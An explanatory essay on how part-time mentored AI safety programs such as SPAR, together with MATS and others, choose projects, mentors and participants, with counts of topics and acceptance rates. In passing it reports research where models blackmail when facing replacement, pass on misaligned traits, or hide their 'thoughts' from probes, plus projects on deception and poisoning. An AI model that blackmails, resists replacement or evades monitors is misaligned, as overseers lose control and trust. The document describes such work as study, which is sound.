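# How part-time mentored research programs shape alignment research

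## What the programs are and how a round runs

Part-time mentored research programs bring newcomers into AI safety by giving them part of a research project to work on. A participant joins a more experienced researcher for about three months, usually online and alongside a job or a degree, and the team produces a report, a talk or sometimes a paper. The largest such program is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. AI Safety Camp is similar. SPAR calls the supervising researcher a mentor, the participant a mentee, and one run of the program, from applications to final presentations, a round. A single SPAR round now takes in several hundred people, many of whom have never done research before. At that scale, besides training people, the programs may also influence which questions the field studies, what methods it uses and what it publishes.

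### Kinds of alignment research

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and to notice when they don't. Researchers worry that a model can pick up goals or habits in training that its developers did not want and cannot easily see. Most of the work falls into a few kinds, though one project often combines several.

In a finetuning experiment, a researcher trains an existing model further on a small dataset and checks how its behavior has changed. Researchers often use finetuning to build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to show an unwanted trait so that they can study the trait under controlled conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a finetuning project from its own fellowship program. Fellows had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model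 on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned traits passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models came from the same base model.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Other Anthropic fellows released a tool that draws a partial map of the steps a model took to produce a particular output. A user can then change a value inside the model and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

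Behavioral evaluation tests what a model does without examining its internals. Fellows at Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals.

Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work on agents, goals and optimization that does not rely on experiments with current models. A theorist might ask under what conditions an agent that pursues a goal would let people switch it off. This work produces definitions, proofs or arguments.

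Governance research studies the rules and institutions around AI. Strictly speaking, it is related to alignment research rather than part of it, but the same programs host both. SPAR has given prospective mentors two examples of suitable governance projects: a review of risk-assessment techniques and a proposal for international coordination.

### A SPAR round from proposal to Demo Day

A round starts with mentors applying, two or three months before the research begins. For spring 2026, SPAR took mentors' applications from November 5 to December 5, 2025 and released its decisions on December 15. Each prospective mentor proposes a project, which must fit into three months of part-time work by a team small enough for that mentor to supervise. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about the research experience of a late-stage PhD student. It publishes the accepted proposals as a project list,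 from which applicants choose.

The spring 2026 list opened to applicants on December 17 and closed on January 14. Applicants fill in one general form and then answer any questions set by the mentor of each project they choose. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports applying to five projects, two of which had no questions of their own, and having two interviews of about half an hour. Both interviews covered the project and yeedrag's written answers to the mentor's questions.

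Mentors then pick their own teams. They see applications early in the window and can start interviewing immediately. They can take as many people as they think they can supervise, or turn everyone down and cancel the project. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells applicants that the mentor, not the SPAR team, decides whom to shortlist. This division of labor can go wrong. One applicant, yeedrag, was first rejected from all five projects, and both interviewers were surprised and got in touch to ask what had happened. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after talking to the organizers.

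Research ran from February 16 to May 16, 2026. Mentees commit 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10. Over thirteen weeks, a mentee works between 65 and 260 hours, the low end of which is less than two weeks of full-time work. Team size also varies, and SPAR has told mentors that a project may take 5 to 100 hours a week across all its members. It expects mentors to hold a weekly team meeting, check in with each mentee every week or two, stay in regular contact on a platform such as Slack, and use some system for tracking tasks. Both mentors and mentees may take on more than one project, although SPAR has said that an organizer will contact any mentee whose commitments total more than 30 hours a week.

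As of 2025, SPAR paid no one a salary for this work, and its website described it as a volunteer program. Projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000 for research expenses, mainly computing time and paid access to commercial models.

For the three-month spring 2025 round, SPAR (2025) required a midterm report and a final report and added an optional poster session, reasoning that mentors and mentees both need "legible outputs" from a project. A legible output is a result that an outsider, such as an employer or a funder, can judge quickly. SPAR's later pages for mentors mention "regular written reports" without specifying midterm and final dates.

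The round closes with Demo Day, an online conference. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, Baron and Covarrubias, 2025) gives the schedule for the fall 2025 round, which had more than 90 projects to show. Posters ran from 9:00 to 10:30 a.m. Pacific time. A visitor who tried to see them all would have had about a minute for each, so teams had reason to make their work easy to grasp. An hour of short talks came next, then a career fair, open first to participants only and then to the public. The organizations at the fair included METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the funder Coefficient Giving. Prizes followed at 1:00 p.m. SPAR reports $7,000 in prize money for the year before the spring 2026 round.

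Teams may continue after the three months, and SPAR reports that many do, so a paper that appears in the autumn may well have begun in a spring round.

### SPAR's growth and its funding

SPAR began in spring 2023, when the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for about a dozen projects. The name and many of the materials came from an earlier program at Stanford, and a similar program in Oxford also served as a model. According to BASIS (2023), university groups that tried to run research programs by themselves kept running short of organizers and mentors, and one central program for many universities could ease both shortages. The organizers also believed that plenty of researchers had "implementation-ready" ideas and would welcome a team of students to carry them out.

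Two features of that first design have lasted. BASIS gave mentors complete freedom over interviews, selectivity and the number of mentees, partly hoping to attract senior people. It also set a lower bar for mentors than MATS, the best-known full-time program, and invited graduate students and some MATS participants to lead teams of undergraduates.

The next round, in fall 2023, was already a joint effort of groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, and SPAR counted 18 projects in the first of its two waves. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety, then took the program over. Growth since then has been steep:

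- In spring 2025, SPAR offered 46 projects.
- For fall 2025, SPAR (2025) announced more than 80 and planned to accept over 200 mentees.
- In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130, and stated that it had not changed its admission bar for mentors in order to get there.
- In the latest round, 6,000 people applied, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

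Kairos adds that a lot of the new applications seem weaker, though the number of strong ones has risen as well, if less quickly.

Until recently, Kairos ran SPAR and its other programs with a very small staff, which numbered three in January 2026. It describes its strategy up to then as building programs with a low cost per additional participant. Three people cannot supervise 130 research projects, so any scientific direction a SPAR project gets comes from its mentor.

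That may change somewhat, because Kairos now has much more money. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has granted it $50 million over two years. Besides SPAR, the grant funds Pathfinder, which supports AI safety groups at universities, the Global Challenges Project's workshops, a residency that trains people for non-research jobs, and several new ventures, including an incubator for new organizations. In its announcement, Kairos gives no separate figure for SPAR, but says the program should put less emphasis on keeping costs such as computing low and should hire research managers to support newer mentors. The field has few large funders, and Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money in AI safety, according to a rough estimate in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026).

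### AI Safety Camp and the full-time programs

AI Safety Camp is also part-time and runs online for about three months. AI Safety Camp (2025) announced its eleventh edition for January to April 2026. Its supervisors, called project leads or research leads, need not be established researchers. They can qualify with one year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organization, or a completed research program, including an earlier AI Safety Camp. The camp expects leads to take an active part in the work, so a lead is closer to the head of a small team than to an outside adviser.

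AI Safety Camp's organizers are more involved in projects at the start than SPAR's are, judging by SPAR's descriptions of its process. Camp staff comment on draft project plans and help improve them before the list opens to team members. After that, the two programs are similar. Leads read the applications and choose their teams, the teams meet weekly and set their own working hours, and the round ends with presentations, usually at an online conference. Some teams continue afterward, though the camp advises people not to promise this in advance.

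Two full-time programs publish more about themselves and so make useful comparisons. MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, brings fellows (called scholars in older documents) to Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. They work a total of 400 to 480 hours, compared with at most about 260 for a SPAR mentee. Fellows develop their research direction with a mentor, whom they meet for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager. They traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. MATS also offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it has accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one. For autumn 2026, it offered $5,000 a month for living expenses, plus housing and meals, and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026).

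The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. The questions have to be empirical and fit the company's research priorities. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Each gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over a full fellowship. A SPAR team can apply for half that amount, shared among its members.

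| Program | Hours per week | Length | Pay for participants | Size | Who proposes the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 5–20 | 3 months, optional continuation | None as of 2025 | Well over 500 mentees expected in the latest round | Mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | Set by each team | 3 months | – | 29 projects in 2024 | Project lead, with comments from organizers |
| MATS | 40 | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months for some | $5,000 a month, housing and meals | Three cohorts a year from 2026 | Fellow and mentor together |
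| Anthropic Fellows Program | Full-time | 4 months | Stipend | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Anthropic mentors pitch, fellows choose |

*A dash marks a missing figure.*

All four programs belong to a larger group. In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates, writing for Kairos and for Constellation, a research center that hosts AI safety organizations, estimated in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that 20 programs would have 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows that year. The figure is a projection from a separate analysis, which combined public and private information with extrapolations from actual data through late 2024. It covers both part-time and full-time programs, including several that deal only with policy, and could count someone twice if they went through SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn. The post was also written to argue that the field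 trains plenty of researchers but too few managers and organizers, and it announced a new residency to fill that gap.

Even so, the order of magnitude is believable, since the latest SPAR round alone would account for between a fifth and a quarter of the total. In the same post, Kairos put the number of researchers now working in AI safety at a few thousand, so there would be roughly as many fellows in one year as there are existing researchers.

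## How mentors and organizers decide which topics are on offer

SPAR collects and screens mentors' proposals before mentees apply, so mentees work on topics that others have chosen. Someone who wants to study a question that no mentor has proposed has nothing to apply for in that round. Kairos openly acknowledges the influence this gives the program, telling candidates in its job advertisement *Head of SPAR* that SPAR shapes "who becomes an AI safety researcher and what they work on."

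A program could also let participants choose the topics. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes an AI governance fellowship in which each participant carried out a research project of their own choice with a supervisor. This requires more of newcomers, and people in the field disagree about how well newcomers understand which questions matter. SPAR avoids this problem by starting with mentors and leaving that judgment to them, but the supply of mentors then limits the range of topics.

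### What SPAR accepts from mentors

SPAR's recruiting page for mentors, *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, sets fairly loose conditions for projects. A project needs a "clear theory of change", meaning a plausible account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It must also fall within technical safety, policy and governance, strategy, security or biosecurity. Biosecurity projects need not be about AI, but they must offer some help against biological attacks that AI makes easier. Because everyone works remotely, SPAR typically turns down projects that involve a laboratory.

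Mentors' freedom to choose topics depends on their seniority. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within those areas. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to research they already do. Anyone else needs credentials that clearly fit the project, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases. These precautions are sensible, since a mentor who is new to a topic will struggle to supervise beginners in it. They also mean that newer mentors mostly offer projects that continue their own recent work, which some of them did at MATS.

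Many proposals continue earlier work. On SPAR's spring 2026 list, Georg Lange explains that a previous SPAR team built AI agents to describe individual features inside a language model, and that the new team will try the same with whole circuits of features. Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri are continuing a benchmark they began with other mentees. A few mentors leave more open, though they still set the limits. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) will supervise a mentee's own project if it is highly relevant to the work of MIRI's technical governance team. Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He offer forty candidate ideas about how AI affects what people know and believe.

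Organizers can still change the mix by deciding whom to invite. Most of the 18 projects in the first wave of fall 2023 were alignment research, and in its call for a second wave SPAR said it especially wanted governance and engineering. For fall 2025, Kairos substantially raised the share of policy projects, to more than 30 out of just over 80. In its call for spring 2026 mentors, Kairos opened the program to any project that might help the arrival of very powerful AI go well. It named AI welfare (the interests that AI systems might have) and gradual disempowerment (the possibility that people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their functions). It also accepted biosecurity projects for the first time, and 13 appeared on the list.

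Applicants have much less say over the list. In fall 2025, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR. A mentor with 249 applicants may take a few more people but does not have to, and a topic's popularity does not add another mentor for it. SPAR also spreads demand out by marking projects that have few applications with a badge, letting applicants filter for them, and advising people to apply where their skills fit. Strong demand might persuade organizers to look for similar mentors next time, though SPAR has published nothing to show that this happens.

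### What was on the spring 2026 list

The list has 137 projects, each with a title, a short description and a few tags. The tags are a poor basis for counting. One project that would rebuild language models out of parts that are easier to interpret carries the tag "Economics of AI", and two projects about getting identical outputs from identical inputs carry "Developmental interpretability". The count below therefore goes by the descriptions and gives each project one main subject:

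- Technical alignment covers projects that study or change how AI systems behave or reason, along with the theory behind this.
- Governance and strategy covers rules, institutions, economics, geopolitics and estimates of risk. It includes technical means of checking whether countries keep an agreement.
- Security covers protection against a human attacker or misuser.
- Biosecurity covers every project with that tag.
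- Welfare and philosophy covers the moral and legal status of AI systems, and AI's effect on human reasoning.

Each technical alignment project is also classified by one main method, the one that would answer its central question. A project counts as finetuning only if it mainly relies on training an existing model further, or if such training is its subject.

| Subject or method | Projects | Share of all 137 | Share of the 70 technical projects |
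|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical alignment** | 70 | 51% | 100% |
| Behavioral evaluation | 27 | 20% | 39% |
| Interpretability | 21 | 15% | 30% |
| Finetuning | 13 | 9% | 19% |
| Alignment theory | 3 | 2% | 4% |
| Other or unstated method | 6 | 4% | 9% |
| **Governance and strategy** | 35 | 26% | – |
| **Security** | 14 | 10% | – |
| **Biosecurity** | 13 | 9% | – |
| **Welfare and philosophy** | 5 | 4% | – |

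*Percentages may not add up because of rounding.*

Only about half of the projects at the largest alignment research program are technical alignment research. Governance, security and biosecurity together account for 62 projects, or 45%. In one of them, Alex Mark wants to find out which legal and economic mechanisms displaced Japan's samurai after 1868 and whether AI could displace people in similar ways.

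Within technical alignment, behavioral evaluation comes first. Christos Ziakas and Elliott Thornley propose a benchmark that tests whether models let people shut them down in a wide range of scenarios. Rohan Gupta leads an interpretability project on how well a model can hide its "thoughts" from probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

In one finetuning project, Thilo Hagendorff plans to train models on the AI safety literature, which contains many descriptions of scheming AI, and see whether the models become more deceptive. In another, Niels Warncke would train models to show one trait, such as caution or flattery, and check which other traits change.

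All three theory projects concern the goals and reasoning of idealized agents. Joar Skalse offers two projects on reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behavior in training. One aims to define mathematically how "agentic" a reward function is, and the other to find guarantees for an agent whose reward function leaves out some of what people care about. Paul Rapoport's project would build a learning agent based on infrabayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses fully describes the world.

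The projects that SPAR's organizers and mentors offer tilt most clearly toward experiments on language models and other neural networks. The 61 projects in behavioral evaluation, interpretability and finetuning make up 87% of technical alignment and 45% of the whole list. Finetuning is the least common of these three methods. Behavioral evaluation has twice as many projects, and interpretability also has more. Finetuning outnumbers theory by more than four to one, but theory is scarce compared with all experimental work.

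The finetuning share depends a good deal on how projects are counted. Fewer than a tenth of SPAR's projects rest on finetuning, but another 11 technical projects include some further training as one step or option. Abhay Sheshadri and Arjun Khandelwal, for example, would either improve techniques for auditing models or create new model organisms to audit. Adding these projects brings the total to 24, which is 18% of SPAR's list and 34% of its technical alignment projects.

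Some projects could reasonably go in a different category. Andrew Draganov's project on detecting whether someone has poisoned a model's training data counts as security here, but it would use interpretability. Damiano Fornasiere and Mirko Bronzi propose to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can appear after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They expect it to spread when one model reads another's output, without any finetuning, so the project counts as behavioral evaluation. Moving a handful of such projects would change the percentages by a point or two but not the order of the categories.

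A larger weakness is that the list shows what mentors offered in one round, not what teams did. A mentor can cancel a project, teams differ in size, and a two-sentence description leaves room to change methods later. There is also no count of the whole field by the same rule, so the figures can't show whether finetuning is more common in SPAR than in AI safety research in general.

The topics on offer depend heavily on individual mentors. Six of the 13 finetuning projects have a mentor from one nonprofit, the Center on Long-Term Risk. Daniel Tan mentors or co-mentors four of them, and Warncke leads the other two. Two of the six concern inoculation prompting, in which researchers request a bad behavior in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show it when a prompt doesn't ask for it. If Tan and Warncke had not applied, some of the six might have gone ahead under other mentors,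 but three have no other mentor. Theory depends on even fewer people, and without Skalse it would have had only one project. Outside technical alignment, Charles Martinet offers six of the 35 governance projects and MIRI's staff offer another six, while Anemone Franz offers four of the 13 biosecurity projects.

Having two more theorists or two fewer finetuning researchers as mentors could therefore noticeably change SPAR's mix of topics in a given year without any change in its policy, which is a reason to be careful with trends based on a single round. Garg describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and at SPAR a small number of people choose many of the projects.

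### How MATS reduced its share of interpretability

MATS, the full-time program, has tried harder to manage its mix of topics. In winter 2023-24, 52% of its final presentations featured interpretability research, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Many prospective mentors and fellows wanted to do this kind of work, so MATS could have ended up with so much interpretability research without anyone deciding that it should.

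The organizers thought this was too much. They wanted a varied portfolio, so that some projects would pay off even if other approaches failed, and they saw that the value of one more mentor depended on what the other mentors were doing. They also worried about the effect on the field. MATS then had about 60 fellows, against roughly 500 technical researchers in AI safety altogether, and too many mentors of one kind might steer the whole field without anyone intending it. For later rounds, they planned to take less mechanistic interpretability and more work in three other areas:

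- evaluations;
- scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check;
- control, or measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

They also planned to take on mentors in governance, which MATS had largely left out until then.

Until that point, MATS' executives had chosen the mentors themselves, taking into account trusted experts' opinions of each candidate. They then set up an advisory board. MATS describes the result as a "chain of trust" in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their specific projects. The aim is for the program to make reasonable decisions even though its staff are not specialists in every branch of the field.

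For winter 2024-25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited around 30 and ended up with 12. These 12 came from research nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. Most had several specialties. Six worked on interpretability, six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only one on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are).

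The advisors reviewed 87 applications from researchers who together wanted 223 fellows. MATS expected to have 80 places. Each advisor scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in the advisor's own area, and could also note their confidence in the score, declare a conflict of interest and suggest how many fellows the applicant should get. The median applicant had four reviewers. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average score of 7 or more. From those between 5 and 7, it chose some who would make the research more diverse, partly to offset biases it suspected in its group of advisors. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisors who knew those areas.

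| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

*The tracks add up to 86 applicants, one short of the total that MATS gives. The agency track covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how AI systems learn values.*

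Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, and its share fell from 28% of applicants to 18% of mentors. Interpretability mentors received more fellows on average than mentors in any other track, which raised the share to 23% of fellows. That is still far below 52%, but the 52% figure describes the content of talks, while the 23% figure counts fellows by their mentor's track. An evaluations fellow can easily give a talk that includes some interpretability.

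It is less clear who brought the share down. The organizers had announced that they wanted less mechanistic interpretability, but their rule of thumb was to accept everyone who scored 7 or above. If they followed it, most of the 17 interpretability applicants they rejected had scored below 7, and the reviewers included interpretability specialists. The organizers' own preference would have mattered mainly for applicants who scored between 5 and 7. This is an inference, because MATS has not published scores by track.

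One reader of the account also argued that totals by field gave outsiders too little to check whose judgment they were trusting, and asked for the advisors' names. MATS first replied that anonymity made for more honest ratings, but later named the ten advisors who did not object. They include Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, interpretability researchers who had mentored at MATS the previous winter. Advisors had to declare conflicts, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves. Still, established researchers were judging who else should get to train newcomers, and the board might have had no one who could assess a really unusual approach. The diversity picks help applicants with such approaches only if they score at least 5. MATS also accepted one person because they were very prominent in the field, even though they got in touch after MATS expected to have settled its mentor numbers.

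SPAR has published no comparable account of how it picks mentors, but its project list hints that it mostly accepts the mix of topics that mentors propose. Interpretability is the main method in 30% of its technical alignment projects. At MATS, excluding governance, interpretability researchers made up 34% of mentor applicants and 22% of those accepted, so SPAR's figure is closer to that of the MATS applicants. The comparison is rough because the two programs categorize research differently and the rounds were a year apart.

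MATS has since reorganized its tracks and now lists seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Founder and Field-Building, and Biosecurity. Applicants choose tracks and then "streams" within them. Each stream follows the research agenda of the mentor or mentors who lead it. Interpretability, evaluations and oversight no longer have their own tracks, so the track names no longer indicate how much interpretability work is on offer. Theory does have its own track, which at least guarantees it a visible place. Kairos describes the Founder and Field-Building track as part of a broader shift toward people who can run organizations.

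### Mentors as the main client

At MATS, mentors decide which fellows to admit, with help from the staff. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the program, explained in an online discussion in 2026 why it could not admit fellows by lottery to measure its effect. "Mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client," Kidd wrote. MATS does not pay its mentors, and Kidd said it has no way to make them take fellows they do not want. In Kidd's account, the best mentors want to work only with the best people, and strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

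Kidd's reasoning about the choice of people also applies to the choice of topics. A program that depends on unpaid senior researchers can't easily tell them what to study. In winter 2023-24, MATS asked its mentors what they would give up to take one more fellow, and for 95% the time would have come out of their own projects. Mentors may give up that time for a question they care about, but would have much less reason to do so for one the organizers picked. So organizers influence the agenda mostly by deciding which mentors to admit and how many fellows each one gets, and they have little leverage after admitting a mentor.

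MATS influences which topics are on offer by choosing among mentors. It had more applicants than it could use in winter 2024-25, and 115 people applied to mentor in the following summer round. With that many applicants, it can turn down a good interpretability researcher and take a good evaluations researcher instead. Kidd says that MATS still makes diversity picks among mentors, though the number varies by round, and that fellows' results and feedback affect which mentors it selects next.

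Mentors don't get everything they want, even though they are the main client. Before the winter 2023-24 program, many hoped it would advance their own research agendas. Far fewer said afterward that it had. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

SPAR, with its volunteer mentors and small staff, has depended on its mentors at least as much. Kairos is considering stipends for mentors, according to its advertisement for a head of SPAR. It could offer them for topics that few people propose, though the advertisement mentions no such plan. AI Safety Camp's lists already cover a wider range of topics.

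### What funders ask for

Funders have also had an indirect say in which topics MATS offers. The number of fellows it could support in winter 2023-24 depended on how much money it raised, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. A topic that funders found unconvincing would therefore have made the program smaller. Some members of the advisory board also came from organizations that make grants for AI safety, which gave funders another way to influence the choice of topics.

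There is little public evidence that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, prefers particular research topics. Kairos credits it with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind Kairos's $50 million plan, but the strategy Kairos describes concerns growth, university groups, workshops and people who can run organizations. The extra money for computing at SPAR could still affect which topics are on offer, because experiments on models need computing and theory mostly doesn't.

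Companies tend to be more specific, as Anthropic is with its own fellows. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 to safety researchers, including those outside the mentored programs. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several directions, such as finetuning a model to be better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them. The company also invites other ideas, but it pays in credits for Tinker, its service for finetuning models, so the grants are of little use to a researcher who wants to prove theorems.

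## How applicants are chosen and which skills that favors

SPAR mentors have already chosen a research question, and usually a method, by the time they read applications. Each mentor spends between 26 and 130 hours on a whole round, and teaching someone to program or train a neural network could easily take 26 hours. Mentors therefore have good reason to pick people who can start the planned work in the first week. For an experiment on language models, that usually means people who can already code and know some machine learning.

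SPAR tells applicants that mentors often want "very specific expertise", such as data science, economics, technical writing, a particular programming language or experience with finetuning. Technical projects typically call for strong coding and machine learning skills and a feel for how models behave, while policy projects call for good writing. SPAR advises technical applicants to work through ARENA, a curriculum in machine learning engineering for AI safety, and to practice by replicating published papers. It also says that many past mentees got in without meeting every requirement a project listed.

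The skills an applicant needs depend on the mentor's project. A mentor who plans to finetune a model needs someone who can run the training, and a mentor with a mathematical project presumably needs someone who can write proofs. The mix of skills among people admitted to SPAR therefore mostly reflects the methods that mentors proposed. Admissions still matter for the field because they determine which newcomers get research experience and a reference.

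### How hard it is to get in

In the discussion under Ryan Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that MATS, the full-time program, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who entered the first stage. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. In an earlier comment, Kidd had put the rate at about 15% and added that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

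MATS grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors (*Summer 2022*) to 98 fellows and 57 mentors (*Summer 2025*). If nearly everyone with an offer accepted it, the number of applicants rose from roughly 95 to roughly 2,300, more than twentyfold, while places tripled. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to fewer than two, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows with 100 mentors. A mentor who accepts only one or two people has less room to take a risk on an unusual applicant.

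SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, and Kairos expected to offer "well over 500" places. That implies an acceptance rate of a little more than 8%, or 10% if there were 600 places. Kairos does not specify whether it counts people or applications to individual projects. It probably means people, since the 2,400 applications six months earlier would otherwise average only about 18 per listed project.

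| Program and round | Acceptance rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% | Kidd |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 7% of those who completed all stages | Kidd |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | About 18% | yeedrag, a participant |
| SPAR, latest round | About 8% or somewhat more | Calculated from Kairos's figures |

These rates are weak evidence of how good the accepted people are. Applicants often apply to several programs (yeedrag applied to seven in one season), so the same person can count as a rejection at one program and an acceptance at another.

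Applying to more projects helps. In fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two SPAR projects got into at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that difference may be because more determined or more capable people send more applications. But people with general technical skills can apply widely much more easily than people with unusual ones. On the spring 2026 list, someone who could run experiments on models had 61 projects to choose from, while a theorist had three.

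### What programs test

By yeedrag's count, applying to SPAR took nine hours, including one hour of interviews, and applying to MATS took 22. Unlike SPAR, MATS required a two-hour test from the company CodeSignal on changing and reorganizing existing code. One MATS mentor then asked yeedrag to write a research proposal.

MATS does not select applicants on coding scores alone. Yeedrag got full marks but no offer, and knew of people who got in with 480 or 500 out of 600. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS had never used a uniform selection process. According to MATS, applicants face different evaluations depending on the mentors they apply to, including reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. Neel Nanda, for example, sets applicants a mechanistic interpretability task that takes about ten hours.

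Other full-time programs test different things. Constellation's Astra fellowship gave yeedrag five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. LASR Labs in London tested the fundamentals of machine learning. ERA, another in-person fellowship, held an hour-long final interview full of abstract questions, which yeedrag thought required a solid understanding of AI safety and existential risk. An interview like this can test whether applicants understand the problem, but ERA's needed a knowledgeable interviewer and came only after earlier rounds had removed most applicants. SPAR's mentors have less time for such interviews. Kairos says the surge in applications has forced it to automate more of its screening, but it has not said what criteria the automated steps use.

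A program's aim also affects whom it picks. Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for the people it can move fastest into leading research or building up the field, so that they can supervise others, rather than the people it could improve the most. That favors applicants who are already far along. SPAR is more open to beginners, but a SPAR mentor who wants a project finished in three months has a similar reason to prefer experienced applicants.

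### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS has tried to find out what employers want, partly to decide whom to train. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones, Fitzgerald and Kidd reported on 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others. They divided researchers into three types:

- A **Connector** is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to experiments and uses original ideas to decide which experiments are worth doing. Most Connectors can run experiments too. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment theorist, is one of their examples.
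- An **Iterator** is a strong experimenter who works in quick cycles, learning from each result what to try next. Their main example is Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher.
- An **Amplifier** knows enough to do research but contributes most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

Most employers asked for Iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first. Many had formed around one Connector's idea and had little need for a second. Those with 10 to 30 staff prioritized Amplifiers, who could take over management. Academics wanted Iterators most but valued Connectors more than the companies did. Even funders of independent researchers, who could in principle back new ideas, preferred proposals within a few established directions.

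Few organizations wanted to hire Connectors, although many would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. Most organizations would have made an exception for someone experienced with a record of good ideas, but a newcomer can't have such a record.

Iterators are also easier to recognize. The same post suggests comparing two researchers' papers or code contributions, or how quickly each finished a coding test if their scores were equal. Interviewees generally thought that recognizing a good Connector took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. A SPAR mentor has only a few written answers and perhaps half an hour to assess an applicant. A mentor who would like a Connector may therefore choose an Iterator because the evidence for an Iterator is better.

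The interviews are a reasonable but rough guide to hiring in 2024. MATS chose the interviewees, kept them anonymous and published its own synthesis without saying how many people held each view. John Teichman's follow-up for MATS, *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, has the same limits. It draws on 23 interviews from late 2025 and again found a strong preference for Iterators, along with growing demand for Amplifiers. Most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more experimental work. Teichman also suggested that training people who can set research agendas might be worth more to the field than adding people to existing agendas.

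When supervision is scarce, employers favor the same kinds of applicants as mentors do. Teichman found that organizations with too few senior researchers hire only people who need little guidance, and trust a reference from a known colleague more than credentials or even publications. A part-time project can lead to such a reference, which would mostly describe how well the participant carried out someone else's plan.

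### The dispute over MATS fellows

Whether this kind of selection is good for the field came up in late 2025, when Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every round. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had obviously been getting worse for several rounds. He said half the participants finished the program unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. He allowed that they might be better machine learning researchers but said they were worse contributors to the field than people in the early rounds.

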